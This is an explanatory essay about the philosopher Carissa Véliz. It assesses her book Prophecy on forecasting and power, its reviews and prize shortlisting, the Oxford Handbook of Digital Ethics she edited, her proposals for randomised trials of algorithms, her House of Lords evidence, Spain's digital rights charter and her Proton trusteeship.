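Véliz's deeper complaint in the Economist essay is that forecasting people like the weather treats them as objects with no say in what they become. But a bank has to decide somehow, and a human manager who turns Ana down is also guessing about her future. A bank could check its program better by lending to a random sample of the people the program rejects and seeing how many repay. Véliz had made a similar suggestion when she told Hendrix that algorithms should go through randomised trials before release, as medicines do.

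Some forecasts help prevent what they predict. Before their 1971 fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest, and Véliz thinks this drove Frazier to fight harder than ever and win. She uses the story to recommend defiance. It also shows that a forecast can push people toward or away from the predicted outcome, so it isn't always self-fulfilling.

### Executives, doom and preparation

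Véliz writes that technology executives are "doing marketing, not science" when they describe the future of technology. If the head of an AI company says that AI will soon do most office work, other companies may believe it, buy the product and reorganise around it, making the forecast come true. *Lawfare*'s podcast (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026) presents her view that AI is the new Oracle of Delphi and that executives are the new prophets. Executives' interest in being believed is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong. People can also test claims about what AI can already do.

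Véliz calls large language models "the ultimate bullshitters", in the philosophical sense of speakers who want to persuade and don't care about the truth, and says that they don't know what they don't know. By late 2026 this was at best half right. Models still make things up, and some guess much more often than others when they lack an answer. But developers also train them on whether their answers are correct, and models have produced new mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Véliz limited her claim to models "as they are currently designed", and the design has been changing. The proofs are also evidence against her view that a system that learns from past data can't come up with anything new. Her example is the sitcom *Seinfeld*, which she says no algorithm would have chosen, but test audiences didn't like it either.

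Her suspicion extends to predictions of catastrophe. The philosopher Nigel Warburton, who interviewed her for the website Five Books, places today's warnings about AI in the same tradition as the Greek oracles, and the title of the Maybe episode pairs hype with doom. A warning can serve the person who gives it, for example by making a product sound immensely powerful. But people who warn of a disaster usually hope to be proved wrong, and they want others to do what Véliz recommends and treat the forecast as an invitation to defy it. *Privacy Is Power* is full of such warnings. At its launch she called the data economy a ticking bomb and said that what had happened under the Nazis would happen again. Those warnings seem acceptable, so a warning about AI should also be judged on its evidence.

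According to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, *Prophecy* claims that a free and robust society needs better preparation, not more prediction. At the launch of *Privacy Is Power*, Véliz said that hackers who controlled a tenth of a country's electrical appliances could bring down its power grid. A country can make those appliances more secure without knowing when hackers will attack. Preparation does require some forecasting, because no country can afford to guard against everything and each must decide which dangers are likely enough to spend money on. But a rough judgement is often enough, and a government that has prepared for several possible futures loses less when its forecast is wrong.

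### Forecasts with a score

Some forecasters keep records that anyone can check. A weather app is well calibrated if it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which it gave a 60 per cent chance. One can also score a single forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A 60 per cent forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. In the Maybe interview, Véliz grants that a calibrated app's guess may be very good and very useful, but insists that it's still a guess.

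This is true, but scoring forecasts weakens her argument. It separates educated guesses from bluff, which is what she wants readers to do. An executive who had to give a date and a probability for each forecast would soon have a record they could be held accountable for.

But scores don't help when the forecaster can affect the result. Suppose a lender gives Ana a 90 per cent chance of default and therefore charges her a ruinous rate. If she then defaults, the forecast earns a nearly perfect score of 0.01. Véliz's own extreme example is that one can easily predict where somebody will be tomorrow by putting them in jail. The problem is worse when people can make money from the result. She reports that strangers threatened a journalist to make him change a story about a missile strike, because they stood to win a $900,000 bet on a prediction market. Her charge of bluffing therefore doesn't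 apply to forecasts with a good record, but her charge about power still does if the forecaster can bring about the outcome.

Véliz goes too far when she says that accurate prediction of what people do is a sign of manipulation and tyranny. We can predict that most drivers will stop at red lights, and that a good friend will turn up when she said she would, without anyone having to control them.

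### Reviews and prizes

Most reviewers liked *Prophecy*, though several found it untidy. In a Wall Street Journal review excerpted on Book Marks, Julian Baggini called it "a little disjointed", with "clunky transitions" between sections, but thought its insights and examples made up for this and that it ought to change how people think about prediction. Jennifer Szalai, in a New York Times review quoted by Penguin Random House (2026), called it "irreducibly idiosyncratic" and said that it "can expand our sense of possibility". The Financial Times reviewer, excerpted on BookBrowse, found it "ingenious, scathing and often profound". The Texas reviewer thought it was less tight than *Privacy Is Power* and found most of its criticisms of AI familiar, though well argued.

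Martin Cohen was the least persuaded. In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), he objects that some statements about the future are plainly true, such as "two plus two will still equal four tomorrow" and "the sun will rise in the east." The sunrise is the better example, because the arithmetic isn't about tomorrow in particular. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true today, and Véliz treats one side as obvious. Her political argument doesn't need that assumption. Louis's astrologer would have had the same hold over him even if the date of the king's death had been a fact all along, provided that nobody could know it.

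Cohen also dislikes the ending, where Véliz praises the joy of missing out on the prophets' tricks and says that prophets lose their influence over people who don't want worldly power. He asks whether someone trying to stop the bombing of civilians is wrong to want power. This criticism is harder to answer. *Privacy Is Power* told readers to write to their political representatives, and Véliz would probably have agreed with Cohen when she wrote it.

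The Economist included *Privacy Is Power* among its books of the year for 2020. *Prophecy* was one of six books shortlisted on 6 October for the 2026 Financial Times Business Book of the Year, according to *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year* (Roush, 2026), although the book's American publisher mentions only the longlist. Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year* reports that the £30,000 prize went on 2 December to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Véliz and the other four runners-up received £10,000 each.

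## Edited volumes, policy advice and public standing

Véliz's largest project as an editor is *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, which runs to nearly 800 pages. In each of its 37 chapters, philosophers survey one topic and suggest where research should go next. Its eight parts cover ethical theory, social media and free speech, friendship and sex, the design of technology, justice, health, privacy and security, and the future.

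The volume covers a much wider range of subjects than Véliz's own research. Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi write about value alignment, or getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have. Their chapter is in the part on design, near chapters on persuasive technology and digital nudging, so readers encounter alignment as a problem for people who are building things now. In the last part, which also covers brain uploading and the automation of democracy, Karina Vold and Daniel Harris ask how AI could threaten human survival. Véliz gave that subject a full chapter even though she is suspicious of people who predict an AI catastrophe.

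She also included two philosophers who disagree with her about privacy, though their chapters are on other subjects. Kevin Macnish co-wrote the chapter on cybersecurity, and Lauritz Munch co-wrote the one on price discrimination. Véliz's own chapter is on the surveillance delusion.

Catalogues give different dates for the Handbook, partly because some of it appeared online first. Vincent Müller's opening chapter, *The history of digital ethics*, came out in 2022, a year before the printed book. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 12 December 2023, according to the bookseller LoveReading, but its copyright year is 2024. In 2023, Véliz and Steven Cahn also published *Privacy*, the anthology of philosophical papers on Hertford College's list.

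### Lessons from medicine

Véliz often compares digital ethics with medical ethics, and in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019) she explains what she wants technology companies to copy from it. She argues that medical ethics developed fully only in the 1970s, after scandals and new machines made it necessary. In 1972, for example, The New York Times revealed that researchers in the Tuskegee experiment had left people with syphilis untreated for four decades. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors had no training to decide whether such a patient was dead.

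She thinks technology companies are now in a similar position. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", reminds her of Hippocrates telling doctors to do no harm. The motto is little help to an engineer, because hardly anybody thinks of themselves as evil.

Véliz wants an independent body to write an international code of ethics, because companies can write vague principles and quietly change them. The code wouldn't be law, but she also wants programmers and engineers to be licensed. Anyone who broke the code could then lose the right to work, as a doctor can for having a sexual relationship with a patient.

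Every technology company would also have an ethics committee, with at least a technical expert, an ethicist, a lawyer, a risk specialist and a member of the public. The committee could block grossly unethical projects. In less clear cases, managers could ignore its advice, but they would face worse consequences if things went wrong. Committee members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended.

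The article's other lesson is respect for autonomy. In 1847 the American Medical Association wanted patients to obey their doctors promptly and keep their "crude opinions" to themselves, but it now recognises their right to refuse treatment. Véliz complains that technology companies still impose decisions on people, for example by changing terms of service without notice, and design products that constantly distract people from their own goals.

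Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), doubts that what worked in medicine will work for AI. Doctors broadly share an aim, a long professional tradition and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and the law holds them to account. AI developers have little of this. Véliz concedes that digital technology is more political than medicine and more dominated by private companies. The licences and fiduciary duties she recommends would supply some of what Mittelstadt finds missing, but governments would have to impose them. Otherwise, a company can dissolve a committee it dislikes. Véliz's article cites a news report that Google dissolved an AI ethics board a week after forming it.

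### Testing algorithms like drugs

Two years later Véliz borrowed a more specific idea from medicine, the randomised controlled trial. In *We should test AI the way the FDA tests medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), she proposed such trials for algorithms that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. An agency like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, would ensure that each algorithm had been tested enough before anyone used it on the public. She mentions a Michigan program whose defect came to light only after it had falsely accused 34,000 unemployed people of fraud.

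Her example is a hiring algorithm. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and the employer randomly splits them into two groups of 500. The algorithm decides who gets hired in one group, and human recruiters decide in the other. The algorithm also scores the recruiters' group, but nobody acts on those scores. Suppose it would have rejected 300 of these 500 people, and the recruiters hire 40 of those 300. If 30 of the 40 turn out to be good employees, the employer learns that the algorithm would have turned away 30 good people, which nobody would have known without the trial.

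The trial still provides no evidence about the other 260, whom the recruiters rejected too. The 40 may also have been unusually good, since the recruiters presumably saw something in them. So the trial can show that an algorithm misses good candidates, but not how often it is wrong overall. To measure that, the employer would have to hire some people at random.

A harder problem is that an algorithm and the people it assesses change after a trial, while a drug stays the same. Véliz had herself told a parliamentary committee four months earlier that an algorithm that is accurate today may not be accurate in five years, so she wanted regulators to audit algorithms regularly. It can take years to see whether somebody was a good hire, and by then the company may have replaced the algorithm. Trials are much better suited to a program that makes one kind of decision and changes slowly than to a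 chatbot, which has thousands of uses and no single result to count.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

That committee was the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. Véliz appeared before it on 23 February 2021 with Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute. The committee's transcript, *Freedom of expression online* (2021), is a good record of how she argues with legislators.

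Véliz said that social media companies want people to stay online so that they can collect more data, and that hate speech and fake news hold people's attention best. She argued that if Parliament banned the trade in personal data, companies would lose this incentive and less speech would need restricting. This is probably too hopeful, because a platform that showed everybody the same advertisements would still earn more the longer people stayed. Her other suggestion, that users pay, deals with this problem better. She cited a calculation in Forbes that Google earned only about $10 a year from each user.

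Her most unusual proposal, from her 2019 paper *Online Masquerade*, is for an institution to give each person two or three pseudonyms for life and keep the link to their real name secret. Somebody who abused others could lose a pseudonym and would have to be more careful with the next. If they sent a death threat, the institution would give their name to the police. Véliz thinks full anonymity protects people who send threats, while requiring real names silences people with unpopular opinions. John Locke published his *Two Treatises of Government* anonymously, and she doubts that all such works would have appeared otherwise.

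The committee's chair, Lord Gilbert, asked who would decide which speech was bad enough. Véliz suggested an international body set up by democracies, and said that she didn't have all the answers. Her own work brings out another difficulty, which is that the institution would hold a list of who had written what under every pseudonym. In a hostile government's hands, that list could be as dangerous as the Dutch population register was. Her scheme would need protection against a government that seized the list, and a duty of loyalty to the people on it would not be enough.

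Another member, Lord Vaizey, asked whether platforms should be liable for their algorithms as they might be for a rogue employee. Véliz said they should be even more liable, because employees are moral agents who make their own decisions, whereas an algorithm is a tool the company designed for its own profit. Her answer applied the argument of "Moral zombies". She also wanted a new regulator for the largest technology companies, partly funded by those companies, and said that people should know when an algorithm has made an important decision about them and what data it used.

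The committee published its report, *Free for All?*, in July 2021. According to SCL's *House of Lords Select Committee issues report on online freedom of speech* (2021), it covered topics including competition between platforms, the removal of illegal content and platform design. The Lords debated it on 27 October 2022, as Hansard's *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2022) records. Véliz and Wachter had spoken at the twelfth evidence session, so it is hard to say how much either influenced the report.

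### Spain's Digital Rights Charter

Véliz helped to produce a charter of digital rights in Spain as part of an expert group the government set up in June 2020 to advise on it. ESMARTCITY (2020) lists 17 members, most of them lawyers, academics or campaigners, and describes Véliz as a researcher at Oxford. The government also planned to consult the public.

The result, the Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021), has 28 headings, which range from data protection to digital inheritance and technologies that read or alter brain activity. Its stated purpose is to describe how existing rights apply online and to suggest principles for public policy, and it isn't law. The acknowledgements name a coordinator and five rapporteurs, and list Véliz among twelve other experts. According to a footnote, the members did not necessarily agree with every proposal, so any particular clause may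 not express her view.

Some clauses are still close to her ideas. The charter would let people use pseudonyms online wherever a service doesn't need to know who they are, and the authorities could identify them only after a court decision. This is a better safeguard than the one she described to the Lords, where the institution itself could pass a name to the police. People could also challenge automated decisions that affect them and ask for a human to intervene. Public bodies would have to assess an algorithm's possible effects on people's rights while designing it, though this is much less demanding than a randomised trial.

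Elsewhere the charter is far milder than *Privacy Is Power*. It permits profiling wherever existing law does, and it encourages people to donate data for research and innovation.

Although the charter is not binding, Telos, a magazine of the Telefónica foundation, credits it with providing a basis for Spanish laws on employment and algorithmic transparency. In 2025 the government presented a Digital Rights Observatory, which promotes these rights in Spain and abroad, especially in Latin America, according to the Gobierno de España (2025).

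### Boards, consulting and Proton

According to her university profile, Véliz also belongs to UNESCO's Women 4 Ethical AI and sits on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy campaign group. The profile says she has advised the US Congress and the European Commission as well. A research centre at IE University in Madrid published her 2020 report on data and privacy, and a survey of people's views on privacy that she wrote with S. Brooke.

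Her closest known tie to a business is through Proton, which sells encrypted email and other privacy services. In June 2024 its founders gave shares to a new non-profit, the Proton Foundation. TechCrunch's *Privacy app maker Proton transitions to nonprofit foundation structure* (2024) names Véliz as one of the foundation's five trustees, along with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Andy Yen, Proton's chief executive. Proton (2024) describes the foundation as its primary and largest voting shareholder, though this doesn't necessarily mean that it owns most of the shares. The foundation can block a takeover. It has also made over $5 million in grants so far, according to the Proton Foundation's *Building an Internet where people come before profits*.

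Proton does well by Véliz's own test of asking how a company makes its money, because it sells subscriptions and has no need to collect data for advertisers. But she also recommended Proton Mail, along with Signal and DuckDuckGo, in an interview with Proton a couple of months after *Privacy Is Power* came out in September 2020. This was more than three years before she joined the board, so she wasn't speaking as a trustee. The interview has no conflict-of-interest statement, and there may have been nothing to declare at the time. However, it ends with an invitation to open a Proton account, and a note about her later role would help current readers.

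Véliz also works as a consultant for companies, from start-ups to Fortune 500 firms. Her university profile doesn't name her clients. In her 2019 article she complained that industry representatives had weakened the European Commission's guidelines on AI, and argued that private interests can get in the way of impartiality. Her consulting doesn't show that her own judgement has suffered, and companies can hardly improve if no ethicist will talk to them, but readers could better judge her impartiality if they knew who the clients were.

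### Awards, journalism and talks

In 2021 Véliz won the Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy, which the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gives to scholars early in their careers. In 2023 she received the Committed Optimists Award, which is for work that makes the world a better place and isn't specifically academic. Its earlier winners include the linguist Noam Chomsky and Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

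She works in both English and Spanish, and *Privacy Is Power* has appeared in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Hungarian. According to her university profile, she has more than 300 pieces of media coverage, in outlets including The New York Times, the BBC, El País and La Vanguardia. She also gives everyday advice, suggesting in El País in 2024 that people who want a good party ask their friends not to take photographs. She has spoken at TEDx events in Porto, on how privacy can save lives, and in Geneva, on the power of analogue technology. In June 2023 she discussed the scope of digital ethics with Nigel Warburton on the podcast Philosophy Bites.

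Véliz sometimes writes about a subject in the press before she takes it up in her academic work. In January 2016 she and Julia Powles wrote in The Guardian about Europe's efforts to change the ethics of technology companies, when the EU's data protection supervisor was setting up a group of ethics advisers. People hoped the group would produce practical guidelines. Its report appeared in 2018, and in *Three things* (2019) Véliz called it a missed opportunity because the group's members had avoided saying what was right or wrong.
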